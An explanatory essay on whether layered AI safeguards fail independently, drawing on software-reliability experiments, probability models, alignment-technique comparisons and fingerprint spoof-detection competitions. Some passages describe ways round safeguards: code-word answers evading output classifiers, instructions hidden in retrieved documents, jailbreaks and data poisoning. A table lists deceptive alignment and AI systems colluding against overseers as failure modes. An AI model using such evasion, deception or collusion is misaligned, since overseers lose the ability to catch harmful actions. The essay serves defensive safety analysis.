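# Do Stacked AI Safeguards Fail Independently or Together?

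## What are stacked safeguards, and why does it matter whether they fail independently?

In AI safety, a safeguard is a mechanism that can block a harmful input, output or action of an AI system. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually stack several safeguards so that an attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth, and it is much older than AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear power, where operators want the plant to run reliably but also keep surveillance systems and emergency plans in case it doesn't.

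Every layer has a miss rate, the share of attacks it lets through, which a developer can measure by testing that layer alone. The safety of the stack depends on the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that every layer lets through. Calculating the joint rate from the separate rates requires knowing how much the misses overlap. A stack of mediocre safeguards can be very strong if each layer misses different attacks, but it is no stronger than its best layer if they all miss the same ones.

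### The usual layers around a language model

Five kinds of safeguard are common around deployed models, and they differ mainly in the information they have to work with.

An input filter checks the user's prompt before the model processes it. The filter may be a list of forbidden patterns or a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Either kind has access only to the prompt, not to the model's answer. It also doesn't check web pages or files the model opens later, so an attacker can hide instructions there.

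The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. This layer has the whole conversation available, but it is also the target of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates for a set of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of the requests, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The corresponding miss rates, 8.5% and 41%, are for one layer on one set of attacks.

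An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. Some versions read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how attackers exploited this by getting the model to answer in code words that look innocent without the prompt. The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

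A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally on the way to its next word. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a layer of this type. When the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text to the user and runs a separate check.

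The fifth kind matters for agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files or send messages. A gate decides whether to allow each action before it runs. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common version with a rule layer that matches patterns in the text of the action, one or more LLM judges (language models that decide whether to block it), and sometimes a human reviewer. A monitor follows the agent as it works. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and can pause or end a run. It runs alongside the agent without holding each action for approval, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes.

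### How misses and false alarms combine

An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a single false alarm is enough to block a harmless request. Adding a layer can therefore reduce missed attacks while blocking more harmless requests, so Yang measures the two kinds of error on separate sets of cases.

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, the first layer lets 100 through. How many of those also get past the second layer depends on its miss rate for those 100, which may not be 10%.

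If the layers fail independently, a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The second layer then lets through 10 of the 100, and the joint miss rate is 1%, which follows from the product rule (10% × 10%). The joint rate can range from 0%, if the misses never coincide, to 10%, if they always do and all 100 get through. For example, if the second layer misses 40 of the 100, the joint rate is 4%, four times the product estimate, but tests of each layer alone would still show a 10% miss rate.

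In general, for two layers with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$,

$$J = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

where $J$ is the joint miss rate and $m_{2|1}$ is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that the first has already missed. This is always exact. The product rule puts plain $m_2$ in place of $m_{2|1}$, because $m_2$ is the number that a separate test supplies.

Without any assumption about overlap, the separate miss rates of $n$ layers still confine the joint rate to a range:

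$$\max\bigl(0,\; m_1 + \dots + m_n - (n-1)\bigr) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(m_1, \dots, m_n)$$

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound means that a stack never misses more attacks than its best layer does. The lower bound is zero unless the layers are poor. For example, two layers that miss 70% and 60% of attacks must both miss at least 30% of them, because the two rates add up to 130%. For two decent layers, testing each one separately shows only that the stack's miss rate is somewhere between zero and the better layer's own miss rate.

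The stack's false alarm rate can also vary, but much less. If two layers each block 1% of harmless requests, the stack blocks between 1% and 2% of them.

| How the two layers' errors overlap | Attacks that pass both layers (each misses 10%) | Harmless requests blocked (each blocks 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 0% | 2% |
| Independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| Coincide fully | 10% | 1% |

Shared misses let more harmful requests through a stack, while shared false alarms reduce the number of harmless requests it blocks. Two layers could share most of their misses but few of their false alarms, which would be the worst combination. A developer who adds a layer can be fairly sure how many more harmless requests it will block, but much less sure how many more harmful ones it will catch. This difference in certainty grows as layers are added. Dung and Mai imagine ten layers that each fail 10% of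 the time. All ten would fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, and one time in ten if they were fully correlated. If each of those layers also blocked 1% of harmless requests, the stack would block between 1% and 10% of them, and 9.6% if the false alarms were independent.

False alarms on that scale would make a commercial product unviable. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues describe even that as a limit on deploying it. Their new system flags 0.05%. It includes a cascade, in which a first classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. A cascade counts as one layer in the terms above, because the system blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. The second stage can clear harmless exchanges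 that the first flagged, but an attack gets through if either stage misses it. Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data, and in one version about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage.

So it helps to check how the events combine before multiplying their probabilities. Positive dependence can make the product underestimate how often a system is safe. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a caregiver robot that is safe only if all three of its layers work, with made-up success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Multiplying these gives 78.7%. However the failures overlap, all three layers work at least 77.0% of the time. But if the later layers work better on cases the earlier ones handled correctly, as the example supposes, the true figure is 85.7%.

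Another mistake is to count layers that cannot see the attack in question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the product rule to an insurer's assistant, using illustrative detection rates. When a user types malicious instructions straight into the prompt, 40% of attempts get past the model's refusals, 30% past the input classifier and 50% past the output filter, which multiplies to 6%. When the instructions are hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves, 80% of attempts get past the model. Adding the input classifier lowers that only to 76%, because it never reads the document, and adding the output filter lowers it to 42%. A request for records that the user has no right to read passes all three layers every time, and only access control on the documents themselves stops it. The two filters also wrongly block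 4.9% of legitimate requests. The protection that the same three layers provide therefore depends on the attack, even before considering whether their failures are correlated.

### Who relies on layering, and for what

The standard picture of defence in depth is a row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a protection, its holes are the conditions in which it fails, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai trace the image to work by James Reason in 2000 and find defence in depth well established among AI developers. Google DeepMind appeals to it in a 2025 account of its protections against misuse, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

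OpenAI takes the same approach in its documents for Astra, the first model it rates as reaching its "Critical" level of cyber capability. It describes its protection against cyber abuse as layers of model refusals, safety classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abusers. It ran the system card's jailbreak tests on the model without production safeguards and presents the results as a measure of only one layer. It says that classifiers and other safeguards make a successful jailbreak much harder in practice. OpenAI also acknowledges that extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

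The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an official expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also endorses the strategy. It reports that developers are adopting defence in depth to limit the damage when one safeguard fails, and that combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring strengthens overall protection.

That is a modest claim, and the upper bound above nearly guarantees it. Adding a layer to an otherwise unchanged stack cannot let more attacks through, but it may not stop any more either. The word "strengthens" applies equally to a joint miss rate just under 10% and one of 0.01%.

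The strong claim for stacked safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. Yang finds that this reasoning underlies the practice of stacking gates on agents' actions. On this reasoning, if a rule layer misses 13.4% of dangerous actions and an LLM judge misses 10.5%, the two together should miss about 1.4%. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, also multiplies estimated bypass rates across its layers. It then questions whether the layers are independent, because several depend on the meaning of the text, and an attack that evades one of these may evade the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law, makes independence an explicit condition of multiplying the rates, and spreads its safeguards over different mechanisms, models and organisations to get closer to it.

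OpenAI doesn't seem to take independence for granted either. It trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is a sensible precaution and a reason to expect less overlap, but it doesn't measure how much overlap remains. Engineers in other fields make the same distinction. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, warns that counting barriers doesn't generally reveal their combined effect, and that diversity among them can support independence but doesn't guarantee it.

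How much this matters depends on the decision. The modest claim is enough to justify several layers if they are cheap, but it isn't enough for a developer judging whether a dangerous capability is safe to release, because that depends on how many attacks get through. An attacker who picks attempts at random needs 100 tries on average against a joint miss rate of 1%, and ten against a rate of 10%. OpenAI's case for its biological safeguards also rests partly on the argument that somebody building a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a single response that slips past one layer is less worrying. That argument may well be right, but it too depends on how much failures overlap. The extra steps add little protection if whatever defeats the stack once defeats it again at the next step.

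Finding out whether layers fail independently requires testing them all against the same attacks, and fingerprint security has had such tests since before the current AI stacks existed. A fingerprint system often has two fallible layers. A spoof detector checks whether the image comes from a live finger or an artificial copy (a spoof), made of a material such as silicone or gelatine. A matcher checks whether the print belongs to the person claimed. A spoof succeeds only if both layers accept it, while the genuine user is locked out if either one refuses. Errors combine the same way in a stack of AI safeguards. Since 2019, a competition series called LivDet has tested spoof detectors jointly with matchers as well as on their own.

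## Why would two safeguards miss the same attack?

Software engineers faced this question long before AI developers did. In the late 1970s, some of them proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. They expected different teams to make different mistakes, so the correct versions would outvote a faulty one. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million. Airbus applied the idea to its A310 airliner, putting two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls.

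### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same common faults from every version.

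Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already run several million test cases.

Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst version failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

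A stack of safeguards fails when all its layers do, so the closest comparison is with pairs of versions. Knight and Leveson's counts work out to about 13 joint failures per million inputs for the average pair, compared with 0.36 if the versions failed independently. A single version failed about 700 times per million, so requiring both versions to fail cut failures roughly 54-fold, a large reduction but much smaller than the 1,900-fold or so expected from independent failures.

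Pairs varied widely around the average. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine versions failed on all of them ($m_{2|1}$ = 100%), although it failed on only 0.09% of inputs overall ($m_2$). Other pairs failed almost independently. The least reliable version shared 15 failures with one of the Virginia versions, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

Collusion is unlikely to explain the common faults, because they involved versions from both universities. Some students simply made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer works with limited precision. But versions with the same mistake didn't necessarily fail together. This one caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version that had it, and made versions fail on the same input only eight times.

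*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes joint failures that came from apparently unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. These faults were linked by the computation that a particular input required.

They wrote the reply about five years after the experiment, because the result had started a long dispute. Their main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. As the reply quotes them, the critics called the students' programming process casual, the program too small and the 200 acceptance tests too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions, where the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

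Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had reported failure rates. They also argued that the UCLA team had counted identical faults instead of joint failures and had never tested for independence. Judging by the cosine example, I think counting identical faults is a poor substitute for counting joint failures.

 A separate experiment with 20 versions, led by NASA and including one of the critics, also rejected independence.

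Knight and Leveson rejected independence for one small program and left open whether the result would extend to others. N-version programming still helped in their data, and they didn't conclude that it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that majority votes among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios did worse than some single versions. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in the method has revived now that language models write code cheaply. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites two 2026 repeats of the experiment with AI coding agents, both of which found substantial joint failure.

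### The arithmetic of shared difficulty

Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs if some inputs are hard for everyone. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a simple mathematical model of this that applies just as well to safeguards.

Suppose a developer builds two layers separately but by the same process. For each attack $x$, let $t(x)$ be the probability that a layer built this way misses it. A single layer's miss rate is the average of $t(x)$ over all attacks, written $E[t]$.

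Now take one particular attack. Because the developer built the layers separately, a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing that attack, so both miss it with probability $t(x)^2$. Averaging over attacks gives the joint miss rate:

$$J = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

The second step uses the definition of variance, which measures how much $t$ differs from one attack to another. The squared average is the product rule's estimate, and the variance is how far that estimate falls below the joint miss rate. A variance can't be negative, so in this model the product rule never overestimates the joint miss rate, and it is exact only if every attack is equally hard.

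Here is an example with 100 attacks. Ninety are easy, and each layer misses them with probability 0.02. Ten are hard, and each layer misses them with probability 0.6. The miss rate of one layer is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 7.8\%$$

Squaring this gives the product-rule estimate of 0.61%. The true joint rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 3.6\%$$

which is six times as high.

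The first layer changes the mix of attacks that reaches the second. On average, it lets through 7.8 of the 100 attacks, of which 1.8 are easy and 6 are hard. Hard attacks made up 10% of what the first layer faced, but they are 77% of what reaches the second. The second layer therefore misses 47% of the attacks it receives, although it would miss only 7.8% if tested separately.

Adding more layers of the same kind makes the gap wider:

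| Number of layers | Product-rule estimate | True joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 0.61% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.047% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 0.0003% | 0.78% |

After two layers, almost all the surviving attacks are hard ones, and each further layer stops only 40% of those. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern when they modeled versions of a program that vote on the output, using a hypothetical but plausible spread of difficulty. If the versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with shared difficulty it took 17. In their model, adding versions can even make a voting system worse, because on some inputs most versions are wrong. Adding layers doesn't have this effect in a stack where any single layer can block an attack.

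How reliable two layers are does not determine whether they fail independently. If two poor layers each miss any given attack with probability 0.3 and fail independently, the product rule correctly gives a combined miss rate of 9%. Now suppose two excellent layers always catch the same 999 attacks out of 1,000 and always miss the remaining one. Each layer has a miss rate of 0.1%, and so does the stack, but the product rule gives 0.0001%.

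Littlewood and colleagues point out that the model is hard to use in practice. Estimating $t(x)$ for even one attack would require building many layers by the same process and counting how many miss it, which nobody does for a real product. The formula also describes the average over all the pairs the process could have produced, and a particular pair may overlap much more or much less, as Knight and Leveson's versions did. So the model gives a good reason to expect joint misses, but it can't replace testing the actual layers together.

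### Layers that work differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both layers come from the same process and so find the same attacks hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If layers A and B use different methods, each has its own miss probabilities, $t_A(x)$ and $t_B(x)$, and the joint miss rate becomes

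$$J = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$$

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative if A's hard attacks tend to be easy for B. The stack then does better than the product rule predicts.

The earlier example shows how this works. Keep 100 attacks and let each layer have ten hard ones, with the same probabilities as before. Each layer's miss rate is still 7.8%, and the only thing that changes is how many of the hard attacks they have in common:

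| Hard attacks in common | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.61% |
| 0 | 0.27% |

The product rule is exact when the layers share one hard attack out of ten. When they share none, the joint rate is less than half the product-rule estimate. Testing each layer alone would give the same results in all four cases.

The best layer to add may therefore not be the one with the lowest miss rate. Suppose the developer could instead add a layer that misses each attack with probability 0.2, whether the attack is hard or easy. Tested alone, this layer misses 20% of attacks, while a second copy of the original process misses 7.8%. But because it works equally well on hard attacks, the stack with this layer misses only 1.6% of attacks, compared with 3.6% for the stack with the second copy.

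*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) mentions an experiment in which different procedures for finding software faults did better than independence. It also distinguishes three levels of effort, and only the last two can be expected to push the covariance below zero. First, designers can keep the development teams apart, which at best approaches independence. Second, they can require different methods, in the hope that the teams will then have difficulty with different things. Third, they can find out what gets past one layer and design the next to be especially strong there, which requires the most knowledge.

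### When an opponent chooses the cases

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, but attackers choose theirs. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is still the way to reason about attacks, because even if an attacker knows exactly what he is doing, the defender doesn't know what will come next. They reject the conclusion some security specialists drew, that deliberate attacks leave no place for probability in the subject.

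They apply the covariance formula to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. They advise measuring each detector separately on each type of attack. If at least one of the two has a nearly constant miss rate within each type, the developer can apply the product rule within each type and average the results across types. In the 90/10 example, the rule gives 0.04% for easy attacks and 36% for hard ones, and the weighted average is the correct 3.6%. Finding the right types is difficult, and treating all jailbreaks as one type would hide the difference between easy and hard attacks.

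That average weights each type of attack by its share of the attacks that arrive. Littlewood and Strigini remark that attackers control these shares, though they don't build this into their model. In the example, if the attacker sends only the ten hard attacks, each layer misses 60% of them and the stack misses 36%, ten times the rate measured on the original mix. The stack is this weak even though its layers now fail independently. The product rule is exactly right here because all the attacks that arrive are equally hard.

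Layers with no hard attacks in common hold up much better against the same opponent. Every attack is easy for at least one layer to catch, so the joint miss rate can't go above 1.2% (0.6 × 0.02). The joint miss rate for matching layers was 13 times that of complementary layers under random testing, and it rises to 30 times when the attacker chooses the best attack against each stack.

How much redundancy helps also depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that the internet's address system relied on. An attacker who had to break into each building, or guess a separate password for each server, would need about 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers ran software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who found it could break into all of them. Attackers can also reuse a weakness until someone fixes it, so a joint miss that starts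 out rare can become more frequent.

### What AI safeguards have in common

Some attacks may be hard for any safeguard to catch, for instance when a harmful request closely resembles a legitimate one. Other attacks are hard only for safeguards that have something in common. Ghanem lists the main things that AI systems that write, defend and test software might have in common, and most of them also apply to the safeguards around a language model.

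One reason is shared training data. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs had security vulnerabilities, and the models differed only slightly, making broadly the same coding errors. The models learned from much of the same public code, which is a likely source of those errors. Similarly, if two companies train classifiers on the same published collections of jailbreaks, both classifiers will probably be weakest on styles of attack that the collections leave out. An attacker who plants misleading examples in public data could also affect both at once.

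Safeguards are more closely connected when they share a base model. Developers often make a classifier or an LLM judge by further training an existing language model, and two safeguards made from the same model may misread text in the same ways. The connection is closer still when the judge comes from the same family as the model it is judging. Ghanem cites evidence that language models recognise and favour their own output. A probe has a similar weakness because it reads the activations of the model it protects. If a prompt misleads that model about what it is being asked to do, the activations may contain little for the probe to detect.

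Two safeguards can have different training data and base models and still receive the same information. In the case of the insurer's assistant described earlier, a request for records that the user had no right to read passed all three layers because none of them checked access rights. Better classifiers wouldn't have helped. In the model, $t(x)$ is 1 for every layer on such an attack, so adding more layers that receive the same information doesn't change the joint miss rate.

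The last common cause, a shared definition of harm, is the hardest to detect. Developers usually train and test their safeguards against one written policy. If the policy leaves out some kind of harm, every layer will let it through, and the people labelling the test data will mark it as harmless, so the joint miss never appears in the results. Knight and Leveson acknowledged the same gap in their experiment, where a fault common to all 27 versions and the reference program would have gone unnoticed.

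Buying safeguards from different companies only partly solves this problem because, as Ghanem points out, models from different vendors typically still overlap in their training data. Fixed rules, such as a check on access rights, avoid many of the weaknesses that learned classifiers share, but only for the attacks the rules cover. How much each cause contributes has to be measured. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models make the same errors, but Ghanem says nobody has yet measured joint failure across all three software roles he analyses.

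### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

The same worry applies to alignment techniques, the methods that developers use, or might one day use, to make the model itself safe. Dung and Mai, whose ten-layer example appeared earlier, examined seven of them. Most of these techniques shape the model during training instead of blocking an attack, so they aren't strictly layers in a stack. But a developer who combines several hopes that at least one will work when the others don't.

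Three of the seven techniques need relatively few resources and fit easily into current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets the ratings from another model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

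The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies and changes the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results.

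Dung and Mai then chose seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- **Cost:** the technique is too expensive, or weakens the model too much, for developers to adopt it.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their overseers.
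- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

For each combination of technique and condition, they judged from the literature and their own reasoning whether the condition could defeat the technique. "Yes" in the table means it could.

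| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
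| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheap techniques have almost the same weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation match in every column, and RLHF differs only on collusion. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three is highly risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but both are costly, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to pursue them than competing companies.

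Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering the most promising pairing. Representation engineering is vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions in the table, deception and bad generalisation. Debate is vulnerable to five, but it resists deception, so bad generalisation is the only condition to which both are vulnerable. The same reasoning favoured the 20% layer over the 7.8% one. The pairing depends on debate working in practice, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses it.

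They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the table's entries are questionable. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also describe extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear. Cost doesn't fit well with the other six conditions, because a technique that nobody pays for isn't in the stack at all.

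A larger limitation is that a "yes" only means a non-negligible chance of failure. In the covariance formula, the table shows roughly where $t(x)$ is above zero for each technique, but not how high it is or how likely each condition is. Two techniques with identical rows could fail on different occasions, just as the programs of four students who made the same cosine mistake rarely failed together. The table is still a reasonable guide to which combinations to test first.

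## What happened when spoof detectors and matchers were tested together?

The University of Cagliari and Clarkson University founded LivDet, the International Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition, in 2009, and it has run every two years since. Companies and academic teams submit software, which the organisers run on fingerprint images that entrants have not seen. For its first decade, the software contest tested only spoof detectors. The University of Cagliari points out on the competition's website that, in practice, a detector works as part of a recognition system. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series* (Micheletto, Orrù et al., 2022) mentions one forerunner of the joint tests, a contest for fingerprint hardware that received five complete systems in 2017.

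### From finger to decision

A scanner takes an image of the fingerprint, and software extracts features from it. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), commercial systems mostly use minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. When a user enrols, the system stores these features as a template. At each later attempt, the matcher compares the new image with the template of the person the user claims to be. It computes a similarity score and accepts the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

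A good copy of a finger reproduces its minutiae, so an accurate matcher will tend to accept it. The spoof detector uses other evidence in the same image, such as fine texture. Designers can run the detector first and send only the images it accepts to the matcher, or run both and combine the results.

The best copies need the victim's help. A volunteer presses a finger into a soft material, and the forger fills the mould with something like latex, glue or silicone. LivDet's organisers call these copies consensual and treat their quality as the worst case for a detector, though few real victims would cooperate. In 2021 they added a more realistic method, ScreenSpoof, which starts from a photograph of a print that the user left on a phone screen. The survey also describes thieves who took inked fingerprints from registry papers, made polymer copies and used them to withdraw money through India's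 Aadhaar-enabled Payment System.

### What LivDet measures

Under the University of Cagliari's *Challenge 1* rules, each entry returns two scores between 0 and 100 for every image. The liveness score is the detector's estimate that the finger is live. The integrated score is the whole system's estimate that the finger is live and also belongs to the claimed person. For both scores, 50 or more means acceptance. The organisers fix this cut-off, but entrants decide how to scale their scores and how to combine the detector and matcher.

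There are three kinds of attempt: a genuine user, an impostor who presents their own finger, and a spoof of the genuine user's finger. That gives five error rates, which have awkward names but simple meanings:

| Rate | What it covers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| APCER | Detector alone | Share of spoofs accepted as live |
| BPCER | Detector alone | Share of live fingers rejected as spoofs |
| IAPAR (IAPMR before 2023) | Whole system | Share of spoofs accepted as the genuine user |
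| FMR | Whole system | Share of impostors accepted as the genuine user |
| FNMR | Whole system | Share of genuine attempts rejected |

In AI safeguard terms, APCER is the detector's miss rate, and IAPAR and FNMR are the whole system's miss rate and false alarm rate. LivDet doesn't publish the matcher's own miss rate on spoofs, so we can't tell from these tables whether the two layers failed independently.

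The spoofs in the test set come from materials that were absent from the training images, because a defender can't know what an attacker will use. Each edition has also made the test harder in some other way:

| Edition | Complete systems | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | First software contest with integrated scores |
| 2021 | 10 | ScreenSpoof copies in the test set only |
| 2023 | 17 | Two scanners that entrants knew nothing about and had no example spoofs for |
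| 2025 | 4 | No training images supplied; one system worked from phone photographs |

### One detector, two very different systems

Zhejiang University of Technology entered two complete systems in 2019, ZJUT_Det_A and ZJUT_Det_S. *LivDet in Action* (Orrù, Casula and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two differed only in their parameter settings, and their detectors gave identical results. On a Green Bit scanner, each detector was 99.2% accurate and passed only 1.1% of spoofs. As complete systems, however, ZJUT_Det_A rejected 95.9% of impostors and spoofs, while ZJUT_Det_S rejected 30.2%.

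The 30.2% is hard to interpret because the 2019 results combine impostors and spoofs in one figure. A matcher that accepted almost anyone would let in many impostors without letting any more spoofs past the detector. But the published counts suggest that many of the accepted attempts were spoofs. The 1,020 live images produced 4,080 genuine comparisons, four per image, which implies five images of each finger. If the organisers compared each of the 1,224 spoofs with all five live images of its finger, spoofs made up 6,120 of the 12,852 comparisons in the combined figure. ZJUT_Det_S accepted about 8,970 of them. Even if those included all 6,732 impostor comparisons, the system must have accepted more than a third of the spoof comparisons, although its detector passed only about one spoof in 90.

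A system that merges the liveness and similarity scores into one can accept a spoof that its detector caught, which couldn't happen in a stack where any layer can block an attack. Suppose the system averages the two scores, and a spoof gets 20 for liveness and 95 for similarity. The detector has correctly classed it as a fake, but the average is 57.5, which is high enough for the system to accept it.

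Orrù and colleagues also suspect the fusion rule, which combines the two results, though they don't say which rule ZJUT_Det_S used. Two entries from the company Hangzhou Jinglianwen Technology had the same detector results on Green Bit as the Zhejiang pair, and their complete systems rejected 96.6% and 98.7% of impostors and spoofs. So the four systems' rejection rates ranged from 30% to 99%, although their detectors were equally good.

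An earlier experiment shows the effect of the fusion rule more cleanly, and LivDet named its joint test after it. In 2013, Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, in *Anti-spoofing in action*, worked with face recognition instead of fingerprints. Their attacks were printed photographs, photographs on a screen and videos. Without a detector, their face matcher made almost no mistakes on ordinary users and impostors, but it accepted 91.5% of spoofs. They then added a detector and combined the two in four ways. The results for their best detector were:

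| Fusion rule | Spoofs accepted | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers must accept | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Sum of the two scores | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Logistic regression on the two scores | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Polynomial logistic regression | 13.7% | 1.5% |

"Ordinary errors" here means the average of the share of impostors accepted and the share of genuine users rejected. Both kinds of regression use examples to set the weight of each score, and the polynomial version allows a curved boundary between acceptance and rejection.

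With the same matcher and detector, the share of spoofs that got in varied almost fourfold depending on the rule used to combine them. The rules that stopped the most spoofs also made the most ordinary errors. With a weaker detector, based on motion in the video, the gap between rules was wider in absolute terms. The polynomial rule let in 39.6% of spoofs, compared with 11.8% when both layers had to accept. Chingovska and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the user, which seems right, since a bank and a gym would weigh the two kinds of error differently.

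In their table, simply summing the scores let in slightly fewer spoofs than requiring both layers to accept, so merging scores isn't a mistake in itself. But merging removes the guarantee that a second layer can't make the first one worse.

### A system that did worse than its own detector

From 2021 the organisers reported spoofs separately from impostors, so readers could check directly whether an entry had lost that guarantee. *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) gives results for ALD_A, an entry from the University of Naples Federico II. On consensual copies from the Green Bit scanner, its detector passed 23.3% of spoofs, but the complete system accepted 31.1%. The system therefore accepted at least 7.8% of the spoofs after its detector had rejected them.

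ALD_A also accepted 31.2% of impostors and 31.5% of genuine users on the same test, so it did no better than admitting 31% of people at random. The detector wrongly rejected only 0.35% of live fingers, so it wasn't the cause. On the other scanner, made by Dermalog, the same entry accepted 88% of genuine users, 1.4% of consensual spoofs and no impostors. The entrants had probably set up the matching or the fusion badly for Green Bit images.

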